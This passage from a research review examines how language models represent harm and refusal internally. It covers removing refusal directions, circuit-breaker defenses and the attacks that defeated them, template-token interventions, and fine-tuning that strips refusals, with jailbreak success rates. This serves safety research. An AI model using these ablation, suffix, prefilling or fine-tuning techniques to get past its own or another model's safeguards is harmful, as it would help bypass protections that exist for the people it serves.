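Which result came first depends on whether the forum post counts. Arditi and colleagues submitted their paper to a preprint server on 17 June 2024, one week after the paper that named shallow safety alignment. Their paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The forum post came out 44 days before the shallow safety alignment paper and already contained the main finding, including the removal and addition tests and the permanent edit to the weights. If each result is dated by its first public appearance, this internal account of refusal came first.

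In the post, Arditi and colleagues mentioned only preliminary work on jailbreaks. The June paper analyzes one small model, in which an attack suffix suppressed the refusal direction. This internal explanation covered only one kind of attack, and it appeared a week after Qi and colleagues had explained several kinds from models' outputs.

Parts of the result were older than the post. A day after publishing it, Arditi and colleagues expanded the related work section, following a discussion in the comments, to separate their own findings from earlier ones. A 2023 paper on representation engineering (reading and changing concepts in a model's activations) had already extracted harmfulness directions from Vicuna 13B. Adding one raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Other researchers had extracted a refusal direction from multiple-choice questions in 2023, but steering with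 it did not get past refusals in free-form answers. The post's new result was getting past those refusals by removing a single direction.

The representation engineering paper also reported that the directions still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones after a jailbreak suffix had made the model comply. A model might therefore detect harm without refusing, and researchers began studying this possibility seriously in 2025.

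### One direction or several

The 2024 experiments support the claim that refusal is "mediated by a single direction" in the sense that removing one direction is enough to stop refusals. The phrase could also mean that a model has only one direction with this effect, which Wollschläger and colleagues tested in February 2025.

They searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They optimized for three things: removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests almost unchanged, as measured by KL divergence. The resulting directions were about as good as the difference of means at stopping refusals and did less harm to the model's other behavior. The drop in TruthfulQA score, for example, was 40% smaller on average.

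Next they searched for whole sets of directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

$$\mathbf{r}=\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1+\dots+\lambda_N\mathbf{b}_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

of *N* basis vectors **b**_i at right angles to one another. The coefficients cannot be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction would work against the others. A two-dimensional cone, for example, is the quarter-plane between two such vectors. If every direction in it controls refusal, the model has infinitely many refusal directions.

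Wollschläger and colleagues found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from a cone had low attack success rates. The cones worsened faster in small models than in large ones, perhaps because a larger residual stream has room for more separate directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of sampling from larger cones leveled off at four dimensions.

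Two vectors at right angles need not act independently. When the researchers removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, calling two directions representationally independent if removing either one does not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. Even under this criterion they found several directions that controlled refusal, although each additional one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together stopped more refusals than removing one, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the original difference-of-means direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement.

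The model might never use a direction found by optimization. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized attack suffixes that also had to weaken one of the independent directions. The suffixes weakened it substantially and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, similar to the rate from removing the direction. A prompt can therefore weaken the direction, though the experiment does not show that ordinary jailbreaks do.

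The search may have made the directions look more alike than they are. The researchers produced the model's target answers by removing or adding the original difference-of-means direction, then trained every new direction to reproduce those answers. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is underspecified. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, and the safety-related directions resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. But steering along any of them gave the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a common core of features, with additional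 features that affect the style of a particular refusal.

The single direction remains a useful approximation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts it by difference of means in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that adding and removing it had the intended effects. But a defense that protects only this direction could miss the others, and an explanation of fragility that depends on there being only one direction is wrong.

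### Safe and unsafe tasks in a small model

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (July 2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues asked how safety training produces such a separation in the activations and why jailbreaks get past it. Like the November 2023 wrapper study, which Samyak Jain also led, the paper used small, purpose-built models, but this time the models learned to refuse.

Whether a request is harmful often depends on both the task and the thing it applies to. "Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a bicycle" and "tell me the history of bombs" are not. Jain and colleagues call the task the operator and the thing it applies to the operand. They reproduced this structure with meaningless symbols. The operands were strings of 15 to 25 tokens generated by a formal grammar, and each operator was a fixed rule for replacing every token with another. Each input contained two operators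 and one string, and the model had to apply both rules in turn.

The researchers divided the grammar into two halves. In one, eight of ten operators were safe and two were unsafe, and in the other the proportions were reversed. The model therefore had to consider the operator and the string together, much as a language model must notice both "design" and "bomb" in a request. For unsafe inputs, the correct output after safety training was one special token repeated for the length of the answer, representing the stock phrases of a refusal. Two more operators had the same functions as two of the ten but never appeared in safety training, like a language in which the model had not been taught to refuse.

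The models had about three million weights in six transformer blocks. Jain and colleagues combined pretraining and instruction tuning, then safety-trained the models with three methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and unlearning, which directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers. They used two learning rates for each method.

#### Two clusters

Before looking at the weights, they checked whether the model kept safe and unsafe inputs apart in its activations. For each layer they computed the average activation for safe inputs, μ_S, and for unsafe ones, μ_U. They then compared an input's distance from the two averages:

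$$\tau(x)=\|\mathbf{a}(x)-\mu_U\|-\|\mathbf{a}(x)-\mu_S\|.$$

A positive value means the input lies closer to the safe average. After safety training, safe inputs had positive values and unsafe inputs had negative ones, especially in the deeper layers. The methods that produced better refusals also pushed the two clusters further apart.

The clusters also had different shapes. The researchers measured how much the activations in each cluster spread around their average along each axis, using the singular values of the covariance matrix, whose sum is called the nuclear norm. In a model trained with DPO, a single axis accounted for about 62% of the nuclear norm for unsafe inputs and 12% for safe ones. The unsafe cluster had stretched along one axis during training, while the safe cluster had hardly changed shape.

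The 62% describes variation within the unsafe group, whereas the refusal direction runs from the average of one group to the average of the other. The two look similar, but a group can vary mostly along one line and be separated from another group along a different one. Jain and colleagues did not show that the two lines coincide.

#### A narrow change with a large effect

To find what separated the clusters, they took the weights of an MLP matrix before and after safety training and subtracted them:

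$$\Delta W = W_{\text{safety}}-W_{\text{instruction}}.$$

They report that the outputs of this change point mostly in directions the original matrix cannot produce (its left null space), and that the change responds strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the original matrix takes two numbers (*a*, *b*) and outputs (*a*, *b*, 0). A safe input is (1, 0) and an unsafe input is (1, 1). Training changes one of the six weights so that the third output becomes 5*b*. The safe input still gives (1, 0, 0). The unsafe input used to give (1, 1, 0), one unit away from the safe output, and now gives (1, 1, 5). Changing this one weight has moved the unsafe activation five units in a direction the original matrix never used.

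Jain and colleagues describe the change to the weights as minimal. The change is small and affects a narrow range of inputs, but the activations for unsafe inputs move a great deal, and the movement grows as they pass through the layers. A small change in weights therefore does not mean that safety training does little inside a model.

One part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The first matrix in each MLP block turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can cover at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Even a random direction would lie mostly outside them, at an angle whose sine is about 0.87, where 1 means a right angle. A comparison with a model that the researchers fine-tuned only to follow instructions is more informative. That model's weight change lay much less outside the original outputs than the change from safety training did. The researchers also found the pattern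 in the second matrix of each block, where the objection hardly applies because that matrix reduces the 768 numbers to 192.

A further experiment tested whether ΔW causes the separation. Jain and colleagues set the weights to

$$W_{\alpha}=W_{\text{instruction}}+\alpha\,\Delta W,$$

so that α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 the model after it. As α rose, the two clusters moved apart steadily. Going beyond 1, to as much as 1.5, made the models with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks and cost them little on safe inputs. The models trained with DPO or unlearning did not improve in this way. For supervised training, at least, the change pointed in a useful direction but did not go far enough.

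Safety training also made the model less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. The researchers measured sensitivity as the size of the gradient of the model's highest output score with respect to its input. Lower sensitivity to changes in unsafe inputs should make attacks harder to find. The models trained with DPO and unlearning became the least sensitive and were generally harder to attack.

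#### Jailbreaks that resemble safe inputs

Jain and colleagues also used the symbolic set-up to construct jailbreaks based on the two causes proposed in *Jailbroken*. For competing objectives, they either paired a safe operator with an unsafe one or mixed material from both halves of the grammar in the string. For mismatched generalization, they used the operators that safety training had left out. The table shows how accurately the model carried out the instruction it should have refused.

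| Safety training | Learning rate | No attack | Safe and unsafe operators together | Mixed string | Operator absent from safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Medium | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning | Small | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| DPO | Medium | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO | Small | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Supervised | Medium | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
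| Supervised | Small | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

For DPO at the medium learning rate, the success rate ranged from 31.5% to 97.2% depending on the type of jailbreak. The lower figure needs careful interpretation because the same model scored 11.8% without an attack. All six models also scored at least 99.6% at giving the refusal token for ordinary unsafe inputs. The two scores evidently don't add up to 100%, so the "no attack" column is more useful as a baseline than as a failure rate.

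The researchers then found that the activations of successful attacks lay closer to the safe cluster than those of ordinary unsafe inputs, and the stronger the type of attack, the closer they lay. The weight change ΔW strongly affected ordinary unsafe inputs but hardly affected the jailbreaks. In the invented example, a jailbreak would be a rewording that changes the unsafe input from (1, 1) to about (1, 0.1). The third output is then only 0.5, and the model treats the request much as it would a safe one.

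They found the same pattern with an attack that appends one to ten vectors to the input and optimizes their values directly. As the number of vectors rose, the activations moved gradually toward the safe cluster. Sensitivity also shifted toward that of safe inputs, but the two distributions never fully merged.

This gives a mechanism for mismatched generalization. Safety training makes a narrow change to the model that reacts to certain features of unsafe inputs, and a jailbreak keeps the harmful task while removing those features. The explanation also predicts that a strong attack will show up in the activations' distance from the safe cluster, which a researcher could check in any model with open weights. It covers prompt attacks, but the study did not test attacks that fine-tune the model.

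#### What Llama confirmed

Jain and colleagues repeated some of the measurements on real models. They wrote about 50 prompts that combined an operator with an operand, then used GPT-4 to expand these into 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. They ran the expanded set through Llama models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 and 8 billion weights. These checks covered about half of their findings.

| Finding | Small synthetic models | Llama |
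|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters | Yes | Yes, in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B |
| The weight change lies mostly outside the original outputs | Yes | Yes, in Llama-2-7B, measured from the base model |
| Activations for unsafe inputs shift more than those for safe inputs | Yes | Yes, in Llama-2-7B |
| Moving along the weight change separates the clusters | Yes | Yes, in Llama-2-7B |
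| The weight change acts directly on unsafe inputs and hardly on safe ones | Yes | Not tested |
| One axis dominates the unsafe cluster | Yes | Not tested |
| Successful jailbreaks resemble safe inputs | Yes | Not tested |

The second row is also weaker evidence for Llama than for the small models. Meta never released a version of Llama 2 with instruction tuning but no safety training, so the researchers had to subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's, and the difference includes the effects of instruction tuning as well as safety training.

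The most important gap is in the last row, where the explanation of jailbreaks as inputs the model represents as safe rests, in this study, on models with three million weights and a made-up language. Later evidence from real models complicates this explanation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites 2025 work in which models still appeared to represent a request as harmful under jailbreaks that had stopped them from refusing.

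Experiments on the small models also cannot establish whether safety training is shallow in the first-token sense. Jain and colleagues trained these models to output the refusal token at every position of an answer, whereas a chatbot's refusal is an ordinary sentence that begins with one of a few stock phrases. To measure how ΔW acts on an input, they used the activation from which the model predicts its first output token. They therefore found a difference in the activations at the start of an answer, but did not test what the model does when someone else has already written the first few words.

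### Circuit breakers: a defense built on activations

If a jailbreak can make a harmful request look harmless, a defense that depends on recognizing harmful requests will fail. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed interrupting the harmful answer instead. They reasoned that many different prompts can draw out a harmful answer, but the model must represent the harmful content to write it. Training that disrupts this representation should therefore work against attacks nobody has seen yet.

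Their method, Representation Rerouting, uses two collections of text. One contains harmful material, *x*_h, and the other ordinary conversations, *x*_o, whose handling should stay the same. A copy of the original model stays fixed while the new model trains to minimize

$$c_h\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(x_h),\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(x_h))\big)+c_o\,\|\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(x_o)-\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(x_o)\|.$$

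The first term is large when the new model represents harmful text in the same way as the old one, and reaches zero when the two representations are at right angles. The second term penalizes any change in how the model represents ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally. For Llama 3, the researchers applied the method at layers 10 and 20.

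For models that already refuse well, circuit breaking removes the harmful requests from the training data and keeps only the harmful answers. If the requests were included, they would trigger refusal, and the activations that the method needs to change would not appear. The model therefore learns to react to the content of an answer wherever that content occurs. Circuit breaking has a similar purpose to the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, but it doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and the output may become incoherent.

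Zou and colleagues tested two models from around that time. They classified the answers automatically and checked the classifications by hand. The table gives attack success rates for some of the conditions.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Translated requests | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
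| Optimized suffix | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altering refusal directions | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Optimized input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The row on refusal directions is also useful evidence about the earlier findings. A different team, using a different method to find the directions, altered them in the original Llama 3 and raised the attack's success rate from 12.4% to 91.2%. With circuit breakers, the rate was 8.7%, so the defense evidently does not depend much on the refusal that the attack disables.

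Prefilling also became much less effective, although the training did not aim to produce a refusal partway through an answer. In one example, the activations of the modified Llama 3 began to diverge from the original model's while the modified model was still processing a prefilled harmful answer. This supports the claim that harmful content triggers the change. The training worked least well against prompts rewritten by another model, which still succeeded on nearly a quarter of requests with Mistral.

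The method lowered scores on general tests by less than 1%, but it increased refusals of ordinary requests from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, the model was most robust within that category, and training on broad categories generalized better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. So the method does not appear to find a single representation of harm that covers all categories.

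They also tried monitoring the activations without changing them. A small classifier read the activations for each token of an answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if it detected harm. Over five conditions with Llama 3, this reduced the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Reading information already present in the model could therefore provide much of the benefit of circuit breakers. But the attackers in this test did not know about the classifier and did not try to fool it.

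#### A stronger attack a month later

In July 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) tested the claim that circuit breakers withstand optimized input vectors. In this attack, the attacker changes the numbers that represent the tokens instead of choosing words, which requires access to the model's weights. Schwinn made a few simple changes to the attack and reached a 100% success rate against models with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had reported 15.7% and 9.6%.

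The defended models were the same, so the difference came from the attack. Schwinn saw the result as part of a longer pattern of overly optimistic tests of new defenses, and concluded that the original claims of robustness might be overstated. He also cautioned that the finding might not carry over to more realistic attacks. Zou and colleagues had called the optimized-vector attack unrealistically strong. For a company that offers a chatbot without releasing its weights, the results on ordinary prompts matter more, and Schwinn's test does not contradict them.

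The modified models could still produce harmful answers when an attacker pushed their inputs far enough from ordinary text, so the training had blocked the usual ways of getting those answers without removing the models' ability to write them. This counts against the stronger theoretical claim that a harmful answer needs a representation that no attack can avoid.

Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations. None of their ten conditions let the attacker train the model further, so the results do not show whether circuit breakers would withstand the kind of fine-tuning that removed Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals in a few gradient steps.

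## 2025: recognising harm and refusing are separate

By early 2025, researchers could switch a model's refusals on and off with one direction in its activations, but they did not know whether that direction represented harm or only the decision to refuse. The difference matters for explaining jailbreaks. A jailbreak may stop the model from recognising the harm in a request, or the model may answer even though its activations still mark the request as harmful. Three groups investigated this in 2025, and all three studied a few tokens that users never see.

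### The tokens between the request and the answer

A chatbot's software places each request inside a chat template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's answer begins. The closing part of the template is the same for every request. The model has read the whole request when it reaches this part, and it predicts the first word of its answer from the last of these tokens.

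In February 2025, Leong, Yin and colleagues proposed in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that aligned models rely too heavily on these closing tokens when deciding whether to refuse. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. They were looking for the cause of the weakness at the start of answers that Qi and colleagues had described eight months earlier. They tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length.

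They first measured the weights that attention heads give to the tokens so far, which indicate what feeds into the current position. At the last token before the answer, a group of heads gave less weight to the request and more to the template when the request was harmful than when it was harmless. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

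The researchers also intervened on the models, because attention weights alone don't prove that the refusal depends on those tokens. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information its attention heads took from one group of tokens with the information the same heads had taken during a harmless request. A probe at the last layer, which was 98.7% accurate in cross-validation, then estimated how likely the model was to comply. Replacing the information that a few important heads took from the template moved the models strongly toward compliance. Doing the same for the request itself had little effect, and in most models the difference remained even when many heads were replaced. The final token apparently uses a summary already stored at the template tokens rather than information taken directly from the request.

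The effect also appeared in complete answers. With the same kind of replacement at the template positions, the models answered unchanged harmful requests about as often as under three specialized jailbreaks, and sometimes more often. The contrast was largest for the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the jailbreaks fairly well. This intervention requires access to the activations, so it is not a practical attack on a commercial chatbot, but it suggests that a model can look robust because few jailbreaks happen to disturb the template tokens.

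Leong and colleagues described the signal at these tokens as information about harm. But they compared harmful requests, which the models mostly refuse, with harmless ones, which the models mostly answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the signal represents harm or refusal.

### Two positions, two signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (July 2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated recognising harm from refusing by reading the residual stream at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. The model has read the whole instruction at both positions, and only template tokens lie between them. The study used Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023 and two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

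The idea came from a test in which Zhao and colleagues gave the models harmful instructions from AdvBench with and without the closing template tokens.

| Model | Refusals with the closing tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Llama-3 refused far less often when researchers removed a few tokens that contain no information about the request. The test is suggestive but crude, because removing the tokens also means the input no longer matches the format used in training, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

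The better evidence comes from cases where harm and refusal come apart. Models sometimes answer harmful requests, and they sometimes refuse harmless ones. Llama-3, for example, refused a question about a financial trade called a strangle. Zhao and colleagues first computed two average activations at each position and layer, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. They then scored every other instruction by which average it resembled more:

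$$s(\mathbf{h})=\cos(\mathbf{h},\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(\mathbf{h},\mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

A positive score means the activation **h** is closer to the refused harmful group. A harmful instruction that the model answers should score positive if the groups reflect harm and negative if they reflect refusal. On average, the mismatched cases scored as follows.

| Instruction | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
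|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Nearer the refused harmful group | Nearer the answered harmless group |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Nearer the answered harmless group | Nearer the refused harmful group |

The activations grouped by harm at the first position and by refusal at the second in all three models, although in Llama-2 the refusal grouping appeared only in later layers. The researchers also checked neighboring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mismatched case grouped by harm in every model.

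Averaging the score over all layers gives each instruction a harmfulness score at the first position and a refusal score at the second. Zhao and colleagues call these scores the model's "beliefs", though each is only an average difference between two cosine similarities. In Llama-2 the two scores usually rose and fell together. But many harmful requests that the model answered still had positive harmfulness scores, and the harmless requests that it refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores.

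#### Two directions

Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each position, using the same difference of means as Arditi and colleagues. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation for harmful instructions minus the mean for harmless ones, at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the mean for refused instructions minus the mean for answered ones, at the last template token, which Arditi and colleagues had also examined. In Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.57 with the activations of new instructions that the model refused, and −0.14 with those of instructions it answered.

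The refusal direction also varied less with the type of harm than the harmfulness direction did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A model seems to represent different kinds of harm in partly different ways, which then lead to a more uniform refusal.

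*HARC* (2026) later found the separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions diverged most in the late layers. But low similarity between two directions doesn't prove that they have different functions. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examined harm signals for single categories after removing what they shared with general harm. Some of the remaining signals still strengthened the general harm representation in later layers, so directions at right angles in one layer can align in later ones. Wollschläger and colleagues had also found several nearly independent directions that all controlled refusal. To show that harm and refusal are distinct inside a model, Zhao and colleagues needed an experiment in which the two directions have different effects.

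### The reply inversion task

Ordinary steering could not provide this. Adding either direction to harmless instructions made the models refuse them. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer and the refusal direction 100%. Both results are what anyone would expect. A model that represents a request as harmful will tend to refuse it, and so will a model that somebody pushes straight toward refusing. (In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, perhaps because a harm signal alone is not always enough.)

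In the reply inversion task, recognizing harm leads to an agreeable answer. After each instruction, the researchers added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If steering makes a harmless instruction look harmful to the model, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". If steering only makes the model more likely to use refusal language, the answer should stay "No". The results for Qwen2 were as follows.

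| Instruction | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Moves to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Both directions had produced refusals in ordinary use, but here they pushed the answer in opposite ways. Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless instruction also tended to produce "Certainly", although this did not make the instruction look more harmful. This fits the idea that the refusal direction controls whether the model sounds agreeable and has little to do with its assessment of the request.

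The comparison has a flaw that appears only in the paper's appendix. The researchers added the harmfulness direction to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template at the end. Pushing those last tokens toward refusal may simply force the model to answer "No". The researchers used every token because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they added it only to the earlier ones. That first version is the fairer comparison, because both directions are added to the same tokens and only the harmfulness direction reverses the model's assessment. This also suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate, although a missing effect is weaker evidence than an opposite one.

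The researchers also had to word the question differently for different models, because the small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original instruction. This gave them some room to choose wordings that produced the pattern, but two other wordings gave similar results, and so did Llama-3 with a wording of its own.

### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then computed both scores for successful jailbreaks that used optimized suffixes, ready-made jailbreak prompts, or requests rewritten to persuade the model. The first two generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. With persuasion, the harmfulness score sometimes turned negative too, so the model represented the rewritten request as harmless.

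This changes how to read a July 2024 finding by Jain and colleagues that, in small synthetic models, successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs. They measured the activation from which the model predicts its first output token. According to Zhao and colleagues, that position mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. A successful jailbreak and a harmless question would look alike there because the model is going to answer both. The 2024 measurement may be accurate and still be only weak evidence that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look safe to the model.

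The same doubt applies to one of the February 2025 results. Leong and colleagues probed Llama-3-8B at its template tokens and found that the harm signal rose sharply in the middle layers when attacks failed, but only slightly when they succeeded. They concluded that successful attacks stop the model from gathering information about harm. But because the probes were at the template tokens, they may instead have detected whether a refusal was forming.

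The older explanation still works for persuasion, and defending against persuasion would require the model to recognise harm better. Defending against a suffix that leaves the harm signal alone would require a stronger link between the signal and the refusal. Attack success rates cannot tell these problems apart. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about encoded prompts, where the model may have lost its representation of harm or merely stopped using it. The two possibilities call for opposite remedies, but refusal rates look the same either way. The paper tried to settle the question with a probe but withdrew the attempt because the probe was unreliable.

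#### Latent Guard

If the harm signal often survives a jailbreak, it can be used to detect harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard to do this. It flags an instruction if its harmfulness score is positive. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the two averages, and no extra model. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model with eight billion weights that developers use to screen prompts. Each pair of figures in the table gives Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard's.

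| Test cases | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: optimized suffix | 100.0% / 100.0% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100.0% / 97.8% |
| Jailbreaks: persuasion | 41.6% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreaks: ready-made prompts | 100.0% / 76.0% | 100.0% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmless, but the model refused | 100.0% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful, but the model answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

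Latent Guard was more accurate in most of these comparisons, by a wide margin on persuasion. It flags an instruction whenever the harmfulness score is positive, so its accuracy on jailbreaks also roughly measures how often the harm signal remained. The signal remained in nearly all suffix attacks and in 42% to 75% of persuasion attacks. In Qwen2, it remained in only about half of the ready-made prompts, so the claim that these prompts leave the harm signal in place does not hold equally for every model.

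The results were worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, Llama Guard caught 47.2% of the unsafe messages, compared with 34.0% for Latent Guard on Qwen2 and 31.7% on Llama-3. On Llama-2, Latent Guard caught 72.7% but also wrongly flagged 64.7% of the safe messages. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught between 20.0% and 50.9% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding about 50 examples from the relevant category raised this to between 83.3% and 94.7%, which was better than Llama Guard in most categories.

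The poor transfer would be expected if harmfulness directions vary with the type of harm, since averages from a few categories will miss others. It also means that the model "recognizes harm" only in a limited sense. The activations separate harmful from harmless instructions fairly reliably when the text resembles the examples, but no single threshold separates all harmful text from the rest.

### What fine-tuning changes

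Zhao and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning attack, training models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. They produced these answers by steering the same model away from refusal. After training, the models accepted harmful instructions they had not seen before. But the harmfulness scores of those instructions hardly changed, regardless of the number of training examples, and Latent Guard would still have flagged them.

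An appendix to the paper suggests that the refusal signal was still present after fine-tuning. At the last template token, the researchers computed the direction separating the harmful instructions that the fine-tuned model now accepted from harmless ones. Adding this direction to harmless instructions still produced high rates of refusal, much as the original refusal direction did, and the effect weakened only slightly as the number of training examples grew.

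Both signals remained after fine-tuning, but the model complied anyway. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly affects the surface style of responses, which describes the result without explaining it. Elsewhere in the paper they speculate that fine-tuning often acts on the refusal representation, which is hard to reconcile with their own appendix. Part of the difficulty is that the steering test measures what the direction can do when researchers add it to every token of an instruction. In normal use the model has only the signal it produces itself, which may no longer be strong enough to cause a refusal.

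Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to comply without weakening its refusal signal, by strengthening the signal to comply. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives the refusal opening "I" a score of 10 and the compliant opening "Sure" a score of 5. If these are the only candidates, the softmax function gives "I" a probability of 99.3%. If fine-tuning then raises the score for "Sure" to 13 and leaves the score for "I" at 10, the probability of "Sure" rises to 95.3%.

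This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits several earlier results. Qi and colleagues found that a fine-tuning attack produces its largest gradients at the first few tokens. Chen and colleagues restored lost alignment by changing only the final step of the computation. In February 2024, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed refusals even when they froze the weights that mattered most for safety. Many small changes throughout the network might instead bypass the refusal signal, similar to what Yang and colleagues later found in a study of DPO and toxic language. Zhao and colleagues left the effect of fine-tuning on a model's representations to future work.

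The attack was also narrow. The compliant answers came from the same model with its refusal direction suppressed, so the model was trained to imitate itself without refusals. It did not need to learn anything new about harm. An attacker who deliberately trained against the harm signal might well damage it.

Recognition is probably sturdier than refusal because models learn to recognise harm before alignment training. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues concluded from classifiers trained on activations that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and not in alignment. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) could follow this over time in OLMo-3-7B, because its developer, Ai2, released copies of the model from throughout training. A small group of directions that represent moral content formed during pretraining.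 Supervised fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and later training left them unchanged.

The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent in the base model, which is above chance but too low for it to have been carried over directly. Removing it lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero and hardly affected the model's moral judgments, which scored 0.73 in one condition and 0.75 in the other. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is more likely to disrupt something added late in training than something that formed over the whole of pretraining.

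However, moral content includes more than harm, and refusal does depend on part of it. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's refusal decision depended on a single harm direction and was largely unaffected by the rest of the moral content. That causal test used one model and 42 pairs of requests. Llama's refusals seemed to depend on a wider range of moral content.

### Recognition deep into a harmful answer

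The evidence so far does not extend into the answer itself. Leong and colleagues had gone a little further by training probes on the template tokens. Probes from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B could also detect harmful text within the first 50 tokens of an answer. Their defense, which they describe as detaching safety from the template, runs such a probe as the model writes. Whenever the probe detects harm, the defense adds the probe's direction to the activations, which triggers a refusal.

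It reduced the success rate of requests rewritten by another model from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma-2-9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama-3-8B. The success rate of generated suffixes fell from 62.3% to 5.7% on Gemma and from 29.6% to 3.1% on Llama. A handwritten jailbreak prompt that had worked 89.3% of the time on Gemma stopped working completely.

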